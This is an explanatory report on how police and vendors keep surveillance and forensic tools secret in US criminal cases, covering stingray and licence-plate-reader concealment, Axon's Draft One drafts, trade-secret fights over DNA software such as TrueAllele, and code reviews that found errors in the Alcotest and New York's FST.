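Some press accounts of the ACLU's documents mixed up the older and newer terms. Dell Cameron's WIRED report, as quoted in Dissent's (2023) *Docs Show FBI Pressures Cops to Keep Phone Surveillance Secrets*, said that police departments "will routinely agree, if necessary, to drop charges" to protect the technology. The ACLU attributed that requirement to previously released versions of the agreement, and none of the 2020 terms it quoted mentions dropping charges. Techdirt's *The FBI Is Still Pretending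 Stingrays Are Super Secret Cop Spy Tech* described the May 2020 correspondence as an "apparent effort to terminate a criminal case", but it also reported that police were asking for help finding a man wanted for several murders.

The difference affects how easily outsiders can detect the secrecy. A dropped charge or a surprisingly generous plea deal is public, and in Florida it led reporters to the device. When police successfully follow the "lead purposes" terms, the prosecution goes ahead and may end in a conviction, and nothing in the file would make anyone curious.

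### A vendor's agreement: phone unlocking

Grayshift, an American company, sells police a device called GrayKey that unlocks iPhones. It requires customers to sign confidentiality agreements, and Motherboard's *How GrayShift Keeps its iPhone Unlocking Tech Secret* published parts of several in 2021. The Illinois State Police promised that year not to disclose "the existence of any GrayKey features" designed to get around USB Restricted Mode, which Apple introduced in 2018 to make locked phones harder to access. That passage became public, apparently because someone forgot to redact it.

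Grayshift's chief executive, David Miles, told Motherboard that the agreements protect the company's intellectual property and security research. He denied that they were intended to stop police from producing evidence or giving "general information about GrayKey" in court. Police may tell a judge that they used GrayKey and hand over what they extracted, he said, which is much more open than the FBI's terms. But "general information" would not obviously include a method of getting past Apple's protection, and the clause that Illinois signed forbids police from revealing even that the method exists. A defence expert might need to know the method to check whether unlocking the phone had altered its data.

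Phone unlocking is also harder to hide than phone tracking. The defendant usually knows that police have the phone, and the messages or photographs taken from it are often the evidence. So an agreement like Grayshift's tends to conceal how a tool works more than the fact that police used it. Because the vendor wrote the terms, a police force can negotiate them before buying, and a judge can order disclosure in a particular case.

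Some customers wanted more secrecy than that. In 2018 an official in Orlando, Florida, asked the police chief to exempt the GrayKey purchase from public disclosure so that the city's purchasing department would not post a notice of it. The official wanted to protect the force's own forensic techniques.

### Silence that police chose for themselves

The sheriff's office in Wapello County, Iowa, has four automated licence-plate reader (ALPR) cameras from Flock, under a contract signed in late 2024. Its written procedures, dated November 2025, tell deputies not to mention the cameras to the people they stop. They add, in capitals, "DO NOT MENTION ALPR USAGE IN YOUR REPORT OR COMPLAINT UNLESS ABSOLUTELY NECESSARY." If a report has to explain how the deputy found the car, the procedures recommend the phrase "Using county resources". A 404 Media reader obtained the document through a records request,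 and the outlet reported on it in 2026 in *‘DO NOT MENTION ALPR USAGE’*.

The procedures tell deputies to treat a camera alert like intelligence, as "simply a lead that you verified and acted on". Before acting on an alert, a deputy runs the plate through official records to confirm, for example, that the car is stolen or that there is an arrest warrant. Sheriff Don Phillips defended the procedures on the ground that alerts are only leads. He saw no need to reveal a source once the deputy had confirmed the information, and said that disclosure would help criminals avoid the cameras.

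His argument is stronger than the FBI's because the deputy's check can justify the stop on its own. It is a weaker justification for silence when police have used the cameras to reconstruct where a car has been, since checking the plate doesn't reveal the car's earlier movements. Deputies must also tell the truth if an attorney asks them directly about the cameras. That rules out the kind of refusal Detective Cabreja thought he owed the FBI in Baltimore, but it helps only a lawyer who already suspects that police used a camera. Schneier (2026), in *Police Are Hiding Their Use of Flock Surveillance Cameras*, compared the policy with the secrecy around cell-site simulators and considered the earlier secrecy more extreme.

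"County resources" conceals the technology used, just as "confidential source" did when Florida officers wrote it to mean a simulator. The Florida phrase, however, came from the federal government. A Sarasota police sergeant explained in an email that officers had kept the method out of reports at the request of the US Marshals, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Internal Police Emails Show Efforts to Hide Use of Cell Phone Tracking*. After a detective from a neighbouring force described the method in a sworn statement to a judge, the sergeant asked the detective to submit a new statement and seal the old one.

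Nobody has shown that Flock required Wapello County's policy. The company advertises its product as transparent, but its staff have suggested concealment to other customers. *Flock vs. FOIA*, published by HaveIBeenFlocked, a site that campaigns against the company, reproduces a form email that staff sent to police in California in 2024 and in Prosser, Washington, nine months later. Staff wrote that if officers did not consistently enter case numbers with their searches, this "may be a reason to hide the Search Audit", but left the choice to the department. An auditor would want to know about missing case numbers, since they may mean that officers are searching without a case.

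A police intelligence centre in the Houston area, whose members include FBI and immigration officers, told police to be "as vague as permissible" when entering the reason for a Flock search, because members of the public could request the entries, 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reported. The warning came after redaction errors by several departments exposed details of millions of people and vehicles that police had searched for. The centre suggested that people might use the data to retaliate against officers, but gave no evidence that anyone had. Vague entries also weaken internal checks, because supervisors review the same log.

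The US Border Patrol went further with its own plate readers, which it often disguises along highways. Former officials said that it tried for years to keep the programme out of court documents and police reports, and even proposed dropping charges rather than reveal where the readers were and how agents used them. Their accounts appeared in AP's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with suspicious travel patterns* in November 2025, ten years after the FBI's dismissal clause became public.

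This secrecy probably harms defendants most in cases involving face recognition. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) is based on records that reporters obtained from police departments in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 investigations over four years. The Post found that the departments routinely failed to tell defendants about the software, and that officers wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means" or credited a witness or another officer. The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, instructs officers not to reveal the software's use in written reports.

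When police ask a witness to verify a facial recognition lead, the check can fail. A deputy who checks a licence plate consults a separate record, but the witness is judging a person the software chose for resembling the robber. An innocent lookalike may therefore fool the witness as easily as the software, and the witness's agreement then goes into the report as an independent identification. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI*, a summary of the newspaper's series, adds that police often treated matches as evidence of guilt with little or no further investigation.

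These local departments aren't bound by a secrecy agreement with a vendor or federal agency, so a sheriff or police chief can rewrite the policy, and a prosecutor can insist on knowing about every match before filing charges. Written rules may not be enough, since the *Post* also found that police routinely violated municipal codes when using the software.

### Records that the software did not keep

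Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, also sells Draft One, a program that writes police reports. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a version of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a narrative with gaps for the officer to fill. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that it is accurate, and pastes it into the department's records system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported in a July 2025 investigation that the original draft disappeared when the officer closed the window.

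No secrecy agreement was needed, because the program's first draft, which a court might have asked for, no longer existed. EFF gives the example of a report stating that someone "made a threatening gesture". The program drafts reports from sound alone, so either the officer or the software added the gesture. Without the first draft, a defence lawyer has only the officer's memory to establish which, and an officer caught in an error could blame the software.

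Axon's product manager told a roundtable that the company did not store Draft One's output "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague compared the program to a word processor, saying that officers who type their own reports do not have to save every version. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, whereas Draft One's output passes from a company's software to an officer. Axon's user guide gives a more ordinary reason for not saving work in one version of the product, which is to avoid keeping copies of reports outside the department's records system.

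Departments also had trouble identifying which reports the program had helped write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 in about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "Draft One". When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled with a journalist's request in 2024, an Axon employee told them that the company tracked such reports internally, then exported the data for them. Defendants can have trouble getting records that a vendor holds. Stanley and Yu report that police and prosecutors have tried to avoid disclosing information before trial by arguing that a company holds it, not the government.

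California changed this with SB 524. Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524*, a law firm's summary, explains that an agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings went into it. In a statement released by the California State Senate, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association supported the law because police narratives too often "become the default truth". EFF pointed out that Axon would have to change its product, or officers would have to save the drafts themselves. An analysis for the California Legislature contains the opposite claim, that Draft One could already do everything the bill required. That claim is hard to reconcile with the product manager's explanation or with what Axon did next.

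Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a feature, scheduled for December 2025, that lets American police departments keep the original draft. Axon says it built the feature to support new legislation. The feature is off by default, which Axon says gives departments time to update their policies. Outside California, whether the original draft survives may therefore depend on a setting the police control. The guide also explains how to run a report on every officer's use of the program, which EFF could not find in the earlier documentation.

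The feature saves the draft from before the officer began editing, but no later versions. A lawyer can compare the saved draft with the final report to see what changed. The saved draft is less useful for tracing where its own contents came from, because officers can type or dictate extra details before the program writes anything. Axon does not store those details and logs only that the officer supplied some. If the threatening gesture appears in the saved draft but not in the transcript, and the officer did add details, a lawyer cannot tell from Axon's records whether the officer described the gesture or the software made it up.

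## Can defendants examine the software used against them?

A defendant who learns that software helped build the case still has to persuade a judge to let an expert examine it. American courts disagree about when a vendor may refuse, and they have reached opposite decisions about TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program made by Cybergenetics.

Prosecutors turn to TrueAllele for samples that ordinary DNA analysis cannot untangle. In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), Judge Fasciale explained why these samples are difficult. A laboratory normally copies certain segments of DNA, measures their lengths and compares them with a suspect's. A swab from a gun may hold traces of several people, so their segments overlap. Some segments fail to show up at all, and others come from contamination. Programs like TrueAllele model these effects mathematically, a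 method called probabilistic genotyping, and produce a likelihood ratio:

LR = (probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed) ÷ (probability of the same data if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he did not. The odds that he contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they may not be 1,000 to one.

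### How a judge decides a trade-secret claim

In 2012 prosecutors in Los Angeles County charged Martell Chubbs with murdering a 17-year-old in Long Beach in 1977. One laboratory had found that his DNA profile matched sperm from the victim's body and that about one in 10,000 African Americans would have that profile. Prosecutors then sent the sample to Cybergenetics, which used its TrueAllele software and reported a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion. Chubbs's lawyer said that DNA was the only evidence against him, and cited the gap between the two figures as a reason to examine TrueAllele's source code. The California Court of Appeal's *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *People v. Chubbs*, records what followed.

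A defence lawyer can request such material through a discovery motion, which seeks a court order making the prosecution hand over what it or its investigators hold, or through a subpoena, which goes directly to the company. When Chubbs's lawyer filed a discovery motion, prosecutors replied that Cybergenetics had refused to give them the code because it was a trade secret and disclosure would be "financially devastating". The lawyer then obtained a subpoena for Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, which required court orders in both California and Pennsylvania.

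Prosecutors can resist a discovery motion by arguing that the vendor is not part of their team. They did so in a San Diego case about STRmix, a rival DNA program, after a judge ordered them to produce the program, its code and the developer's internal tests. In 2018 an appeals court told the judge to withdraw that order but allowed further proceedings, according to Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)*. In Chubbs's case, prosecutors treated Cybergenetics first as an outsider, then as an investigating agency, and then as an outsider again.

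Once the company objects, California judges follow three steps borrowed from civil lawsuits:

1. The owner shows that the information is a trade secret.
2. The party seeking it makes a "particularized showing" that it is relevant and necessary to the case, and that a fair result probably depends on it.
3. The owner explains why a protective order would not be good enough.

If the defence fails at the second step, the judge never reaches the third.

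The trial judge, Richard Romero, found that withholding the code would "work injustice" because Chubbs had a right to confront the witnesses against him. California's privilege has an exception for such cases. Romero offered Cybergenetics a protective order. Perlin brought an encrypted copy of the code to court in August 2014, but the prosecutors refused to turn it over, so Romero excluded TrueAllele's results from the trial, a sanction that lets a vendor keep its code secret but denies the prosecution the evidence.

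Prosecutors appealed. Chubbs argued that in criminal cases California law allows the owner of a trade secret a protective order and a closed courtroom, but no right to refuse disclosure. The California Court of Appeal replied that it "makes no sense" to force disclosure, even under a protective order, when the defence has not shown that it needs the secret. It found that Chubbs had not shown such a need, and that the right to confront witnesses did not entitle him to privileged material before trial. He pleaded no contest in 2016 and received a sentence of seven years and eight months, according to a slide presentation by Cybergenetics (2022).

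### Proving the need for something nobody has seen

Chubbs's expert, Allan Jamieson, said under oath that reading the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis. The judges objected that he had not explained how he would use the code. They also faulted the defence for not describing what it might find in the code, although Cybergenetics had never shown the code to anyone outside the company.

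The judges also counted the lawyer's own knowledge against her. She had described TrueAllele's methods and assumptions in some detail, and they took this as a sign that she understood the program well enough without the code. A defendant can therefore be refused the code for knowing too little to point to a flaw, or for seeming to know enough already.

Courts need some test for disclosure, or any defendant could demand any supplier's secrets in the hope of finding something. New Jersey's appeals judges applied one in *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), a case about BULLETTRAX, which makes three-dimensional images of bullets. They set aside an order to produce its algorithms because nothing in the record yet showed why the defence experts needed them.

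Three years later, in the face-recognition case *State v. Arteaga*, a different panel in the same state acknowledged the circularity. Judge Hany Mawla, quoted by the New Jersey State Bar Foundation, said that "no one, including us", could tell without seeing the material whether it would help the defendant. He treated that uncertainty as a reason to order disclosure.

Corey Pickett's lawyers got around the problem with evidence about other programs. Police had seen two men fire into a crowd in Jersey City in 2017, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele linked Pickett to a revolver found along his escape route. His expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, had already examined the code of STRmix and of FST, a program written for New York City, and found problems in both. Adams could therefore explain in a 24-page declaration which records he wanted, how he would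 use them and why earlier tests might have missed an error.

The New Jersey Appellate Division accepted this as a "rational basis" for disclosure. But the method works only after another court has let the defence examine a similar program, and only for a defendant who can find an expert like Adams.

### Wexler's argument against the privilege

Wexler, a legal scholar, argues that the privilege should be abolished in criminal proceedings because it has no historical basis, it harms defendants, and owners can protect their secrets without it. Wexler (2026) makes the same argument about AI tools in *AI in Criminal Justice*.

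Her historical case rests on archival research, which Pamela Samuelson summarised in a review for Jotwell. Courts at first recognised no privilege for trade secrets, because they cared more about getting at the truth. They later began protecting secrets to spare witnesses from incriminating themselves. In the early twentieth century the evidence scholar John Wigmore favoured a privilege in civil cases, and Judge Learned Hand opposed one. A model code adopted Wigmore's view, but only for civil cases. California passed the first state privilege for criminal cases in 1991, to stop secrets leaking to the public during a trial. *Chubbs*, 24 years later, was the first appellate decision to use the privilege against a defendant.

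The *Chubbs* judges relied on the wording of California's statute, which sets out a procedure for an owner who wants to assert the privilege "during a criminal proceeding" and so seems to assume that the privilege exists in criminal cases. Wexler's history suggests a narrower reading, since the procedure leads only to a protective order. But judges are freer to act on her history in most states, where earlier judges created the privilege. Legislators would probably have to remove a privilege that is written into a statute.

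The harm to defendants is easier to see, because a defence lawyer without access to the program has to rely on the seller's account of how well it works. Cybergenetics replies that it offers plenty of other information. It gave Chubbs's lawyer patent documents, published articles and operating manuals. It also offered to run a limited set of samples chosen by the defence and to demonstrate the program to defence experts, but it would not supply a working copy, which it priced at $60,000. By the time of Pickett's case, it allowed people to test TrueAllele online without buying it. These concessions help experts look for wrong answers without reading the code, but are less useful for finding out why an answer is wrong.

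Perlin also argued that the defence would learn little from the code. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and he estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. The New Jersey judges used his estimate as a reason against the prosecution's offer to let an expert read the code on a supplied computer and take notes by hand. Adams wanted to run the code and test it with software, which would not take years.

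Wexler's third claim is that protective orders are enough to protect trade secrets. If they satisfy companies that are suing a competitor, they should satisfy a vendor whose code a murder defendant wants to examine, since the defendant is very unlikely to become a competitor. Perlin answered that at least ten other groups had developed similar programs and would find a leaked copy of the code valuable. New Jersey's attorney general added that an order "that offers no protections" is inadequate in a competitive market.

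The leak risk is real, especially because the experts best able to review one company's code have often reviewed its rivals' code too. It justifies strict terms for reviewing the code, which courts have plenty of experience writing. Both sides in Pickett's case agreed that a protective order could solve the problem but failed to agree on one.

### When the terms of access defeat the purpose

Cybergenetics first offered Pickett's expert an inspection under a nondisclosure agreement. A company representative would supervise him and a camera would record him. He could not bring in a phone or tablet, and could take only handwritten notes, which he would have to give to the company. If he breached the agreement, he would automatically be liable for $1,000,000. Adams said that these terms would prevent him from properly documenting his work or consulting biologists and statisticians by email. He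 doubted that any expert would accept the liability.

After months of negotiation, the prosecution dropped several conditions, including the surrender of notes. It still wanted the $1,000,000 penalty and also wanted the defence to carry $3,000,000 of insurance. The defence proposed an order that would bar anyone with a commercial interest in competing software, keep all the material under seal, and make a deliberate breach punishable by civil and criminal sanctions. The order would let Adams run the software he needed and copy relevant pieces of code into his report.

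The New Jersey Appellate Division compared the two proposals with a model order that the federal court in northern California uses for patent disputes. That order has no automatic financial penalty, and it lets experts print parts of the code. The judges found no case with terms as rigid as the company's. They told the trial judge to write a protective order himself and enforce it.

A vendor can therefore truthfully say it offers access even if its terms rule out a serious examination. The trial judge in Pickett's case denied the defence motion partly because the prosecution was willing to let an expert look at the code.

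Vendors and their supporters also argue that secrecy gives companies a reason to develop such tools. Wexler disputes this, but the argument applies to trade secrets generally, not just to those in criminal trials.

Abolishing the privilege would change less than either side sometimes implies, because judges could still reject irrelevant or abusive requests under the ordinary rules of discovery. Chubbs would still have had to show that the code was relevant, but not that he needed it, which was the point on which he lost.

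### Are validation studies enough?

Vendors argue against disclosing code mainly on the ground that outsiders can test a program without it. In a validation study, a laboratory runs the program on many samples and checks the results. If the laboratory mixed the samples itself, it knows whose DNA is in them and can count how often the program implicates someone who did not contribute. A serious programming error should show up as wrong answers. The Pennsylvania Superior Court accepted this reasoning in *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), an early TrueAllele case, and the *Chubbs* judges agreed.

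By 2021 Cybergenetics and police laboratories had carried out 36 such studies of TrueAllele, seven of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The New Jersey Appellate Division looked at who had done the studies. Perlin was an author of six of the seven published ones and had advised on the seventh. The computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews told the court that 35 of the 36 studies involved current or former Cybergenetics employees or law-enforcement agencies. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution cited, which matters because a revision can introduce errors that earlier studies could not have caught.

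The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended in 2016 that independent scientists determine whether the method behind each of these programs is valid and whether the software carries it out correctly. The New Jersey judges found that nobody had answered the second question for TrueAllele. Eighteen courts had refused to order an independent review of its code, but many of them had relied on *Foley*, a decision based on two studies in which Perlin had taken part. The New Jersey judges called this line of cases a "house of cards".

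They also pointed out that a breathalyser's reading can be compared with a blood test, but no laboratory can look up the correct likelihood ratio for a sample, because the number depends on assumptions built into the program. Cybergenetics' own slides show how much those assumptions matter. Nine analyses of the Chubbs data, using different methods and programs, gave results ranging from ten thousand to more than a quintillion. STRmix's result was about 25 quadrillion, and TrueAllele's was the highest.

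All nine results pointed towards Chubbs, and the spread does not show that TrueAllele contains a mistake, since results can differ when some programs use more of the data than others. But the spread does show the limits of testing a program and of reading its code. A few thousand tests on known mixtures can show that a program rarely implicates the wrong person, but they cannot confirm a figure in the quintillions. Someone reading the code can check whether it follows the published method, but not whether the method's assumptions suit a particular sample.

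Prosecutors had a good reply to the claim that only code review finds errors. The working group that writes American guidelines for DNA laboratories calls for testing and does not require code review. The court conceded that testing had first revealed the errors in STRmix. Its developer complained in STRmix (2021) that several briefs in Pickett's case contained incorrect information about the program. FST was a better example for the defence, because outsiders later found significant errors in its code despite validation studies.

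The evidence supports using both independent testing and code review. Independent testing is cheaper and can cover many cases, so it makes sense to do it before any trial. Code review matters most when the tests come from the developer, when the software has changed since the tests, or when the exact number it reports carries great weight with a jury. All three were true of TrueAllele in Pickett's case. TrueAllele did not find Pickett's co-defendant in any of the samples, and the New Jersey judges noted that prosecutors would also need access to the code if a defendant relied on the program to prove innocence.

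### Why other courts decided differently

When New Jersey's appeals judges decided *Pickett*, criminal courts there and in New York admitted a new scientific technique only if the relevant scientists generally accepted it. Lawyers call a hearing on this question a *Frye* hearing, after a 1923 case. In *State v. Olenowski* (2023), New Jersey's Supreme Court replaced that test in criminal cases with a broader test of whether the method is reliable. The *Pickett* judges counted computer scientists, who would want to see code, among the relevant scientists. New York's highest court took a narrower view in *People v. Wakefield* (2022).

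The trial court refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code, and a jury convicted John Wakefield of murder after Perlin testified about the software's results. The Court of Appeals held that the defence did not need the code to contest whether scientists accepted the method. The judges acknowledged that Perlin had co-written most of the validation studies, but said he had disclosed his interest and the defence had not disputed the results. They also rejected the argument that the code was itself a witness whom Wakefield had a right to confront, because his lawyer had been able to question Perlin.

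That answer works only if the person who wrote the program comes to court. Few vendors could send their chief designer to every trial, and the designer may not know where a large program's errors are.

Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, treated how the program weighted each factor as a trade secret. Loomis asked for a new sentence, arguing that the secrecy prevented him from challenging the score's accuracy.

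The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It held that the score had not decided the sentence and that Loomis could check the information used to calculate it, which came from public records and his own answers. The court required future scores to carry a warning that, among other things, the method was secret and some studies had questioned its fairness to minorities. The warning cautions judges but gives no way to find out whether a particular score is wrong. Checking the inputs would not show this either, since a program can give accurate information the wrong weight.

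In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), prosecutors did not plan to show the jury any software result. A gunman had robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, in 2019. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that an employee described a Hispanic man in a black hat, and that police sent camera images to a state intelligence centre for a face-recognition search. A search eventually produced a photograph of Francisco Arteaga, which police used to identify and charge him.

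Arteaga asked how the system worked and how likely it was to be wrong or biased. The trial judge denied the request, but Mawla (2023) reversed that order. *New Jersey v. Arteaga Appellate Decision*, published by the defence lawyers' association NACDL, explains that the ruling relied on *Brady v. Maryland*, which requires prosecutors to hand over evidence favourable to the defendant. Mawla noted that the technology was new, that people helped produce the images, and that no New Jersey court had found it reliable. If the search was poor, a jury might doubt the identification that came from it.

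The prosecution of Tybear Miles for a fatal shooting again raised the question of how far this right extends. An informant knew the suspect by the nickname "Fat Daddy". Police ran a face-recognition search and obtained a mugshot of Miles, which the informant identified. Three other people then recognised him in video from a shop. Prosecutors argued that the software was irrelevant because these witnesses knew Miles and would have led police to him anyway. The New Jersey Appellate Division (2025) ruled in a short order that *Arteaga* applied because the state did not dispute using the technology.

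The New Jersey Supreme Court partly reversed that order in 2026. Biometric Update's *NJ Supreme Court upholds police FRT disclosure requirement* reports that the justices unanimously required police to disclose face-recognition searches to defendants, but not proprietary information such as source code. Justice Fasciale, who had written the *Pickett* opinion, found the lower court's reading of *Arteaga* too broad. *State v. Tybear Miles* stresses that the defendants in *Pickett* and *Arteaga* had each made a specific showing of need.

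| Case | Tool | What the defendant sought | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chubbs* (California, 2015) | TrueAllele (DNA) | Source code | Vendor could refuse | Defence had not shown specifically why it needed the code |
| *Loomis* (Wisconsin, 2016) | COMPAS (risk score) | New sentence without the secret score | Sentence stood | Score was not decisive, and he could check his own data |
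| *Pickett* (New Jersey, 2021) | TrueAllele (DNA) | Source code and development records | Access under a protective order | No independent check that the code followed the method |
| *Wakefield* (New York, 2022) | TrueAllele (DNA) | Source code | Conviction stood | Scientists accepted the method, and the defence could question its author |
| *Arteaga* (New Jersey, 2023) | Face recognition | How the system worked and its errors | Disclosure | New, untested technology that had produced the suspect |
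| *Miles* (New Jersey, 2026) | Face recognition | Similar details | Use disclosed, source code withheld | Lower court had read *Arteaga* too broadly |

The two New Jersey results on source code are easier to reconcile because the software was used differently in each case. In *Pickett*, an expert was going to give the jury TrueAllele's number as evidence, while in *Miles* the search had produced a lead and witnesses made the identification. For a defendant like Miles, knowing about the search may be more useful than seeing the code, since police in many places leave such searches out of their reports. His lawyer can now ask whether the informant recognised the man he knew or agreed with the software's result.

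### The proposed federal rule

In federal court, Rule 702 already requires expert evidence to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A party can try to avoid this standard by offering a program's output without an expert. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gave the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face-recognition system and has no idea how it works. His committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same standard to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert.

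The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026), the committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Some commenters said there was no problem to solve yet, but the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already receiving AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should always have to call an expert or could rely on convincing tests instead.

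On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not recommend adopting it. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. It normally requires an expert, but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note suggests that judges consider these matters, among others:

- whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system
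- whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can get access to it, for example through research licences that are available in practice
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why the process works

This list would give vendors a reason to allow outside testing, because a judge could hold a refusal against the evidence. Good validation studies showing a low error rate could be enough even for a system that nobody can explain, but the judge would ask who had carried them out.

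The rule would have done little for the six defendants in the table, even if their states had copied it. Perlin is an expert witness, so the ordinary rules for experts already governed TrueAllele. In *Arteaga* and *Miles*, the software supplied a lead, and prosecutors relied on witnesses. The federal rules of evidence mostly do not apply at sentencing, where Loomis's score appeared. Rule 707 also governs whether a jury may see the evidence and would not itself entitle a defendant to examine a program. However, a prosecutor who withheld a program might have more trouble getting its output admitted.

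Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to ask experts whether the rule was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking.

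## What did outside examiners find when they gained access?

Outside examiners found faults in several systems that vendors or agencies had kept secret. Most of the coding errors changed few results. Some of the most damaging problems came from outside the code, such as a setting officials had chosen or a calibration step an operator had skipped.

### The Alcotest breath tester

Twenty drivers charged in Middlesex County, New Jersey, challenged the Alcotest, a breath tester made by Draeger Safety Diagnostics. The driver gives two breaths, and the machine measures the alcohol in each twice, once with infrared light and once with an electrochemical fuel cell. It reports the lowest of the four readings if they agree closely enough; otherwise, the driver gives a third breath. A result of 0.08 per cent is enough to convict without other evidence of drunkenness.

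Draeger at first refused to show anyone the source code for its Alcotest breath tester, so the retired judge who heard the evidence had to rely on black-box testing, which checks whether a machine gives the right answer for samples of known strength but not how it calculates that answer. After four months of testimony, he found the Alcotest reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and in *State v. Chun* (2007) the New Jersey Supreme Court let the defendants pay an independent software house to examine the code. Draeger could object to their choice of firm. The reviewers had 90 days and could consider only whether the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests.

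The court's final opinion, *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), describes one error that could produce a wrong result. Three breaths give six readings, but the programmer had set aside memory for only four. The overflow altered the second fuel-cell reading. If that reading was the lowest of the six, the machine skipped it and reported the next lowest, a higher result that counted against the driver. Draeger's own expert identified the error during the review, and the programmer admitted making it.

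The software also contained an undisclosed adjustment. Fuel cells react more slowly as they age and start to read low, so the program could raise a fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. The court accepted the adjustment as scientifically sound but noted that it undercut Draeger's marketing, which had advertised the two measurements as independent. Neither of the independent experts who reviewed the code had noticed the adjustment, and the defence learned of it from Draeger's programmer.

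A change that New Jersey itself requested probably affected more drivers. The state's highest court had long required two readings to fall within 0.01 percentage points of each other. A trial court later misstated the rule, doubling the permitted range. The director of the state's forensic laboratory knew the arithmetic was wrong, but the state had Draeger reprogram the machine to use the wider range. Two readings that averaged 0.08 could now be as far apart as 0.07 and 0.09, instead of 0.075 and 0.085.

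The laboratory director had wanted fewer third breaths, and in Middlesex County they almost disappeared. As a result, some drivers did not get a third test that might have cleared them. The change also hid the memory error, which could occur only after a third breath. Discovering the wider range did not require the source code. The retired judge had recommended narrowing it in his first report, before the code review. The supreme court relied on a comparison of Middlesex's results with those from Pennsauken, where machines had used the older setting.

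The court still found the Alcotest generally reliable. A defence expert had counted thousands of programming errors, but the judges considered most of them matters of style. They barred prosecutors from using results outside the proper range as automatic proof of guilt, ordered the state to recalculate every result that was based on three breaths, and told it to correct the software.

Five years later, the machines were still running the old version. The state said the corrected software would make its database of test results unusable, and that Draeger would stop servicing the model after 2016. In *State v. Chun* (2013), the court excused the state from installing the corrections and let it keep adjusting results by hand on worksheets.

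In 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the Alcotest again, this time because of its calibration. A state police sergeant had failed to use the required thermometer when calibrating machines, a failure that no review of the source code could have found. A law firm's account, *Over 20,000 DWI Charges Undermined by Alcotest, NJ Supreme Court Rules*, counts more than 20,000 affected charges.

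### New York City's DNA program

The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, a public laboratory, owned the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) but refused to show defendants the code, saying it was proprietary. The laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years and received samples from about 50 other jurisdictions.

Kevin Johnson faced a federal gun case after police found two guns in his former girlfriend's apartment. FST gave likelihood ratios of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled FST's source code relevant and let the defence see it under a protective order, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. Nathaniel Adams, the engineer who later gave evidence for Corey Pickett, reviewed the code and wrote that the correctness of the program's behaviour "should be seriously questioned".

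Adams and his colleagues found a function that the laboratory had never disclosed. FST compared DNA at 15 locations, called loci, calculated a likelihood ratio for each and multiplied the ratios together. The function added up the population frequencies of the variants detected at each locus. If the total reached 97 per cent in any of four ethnic groups, the program dropped that locus without telling the user.

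If fourteen loci give a combined ratio of 50 and the fifteenth gives 0.1, which favours the defendant, the ratio for all fifteen is 5, or "limited" support for the prosecution on the laboratory's scale. If the program drops the fifteenth locus, the ratio is 50, or "moderate" support. Dropping a locus can also help a guilty defendant, when the missing data would have supported the prosecution.

The function apparently dated from 2011. Soon after FST went into use, the laboratory found a mathematical problem, took the program offline and rewrote parts of it. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that the laboratory ran a "performance check" on the new version but did not repeat its full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved the program. A laboratory official later said the commission did not need to review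 the change because it had not affected FST's method. In October 2017 Caproni lifted the protective order at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code.

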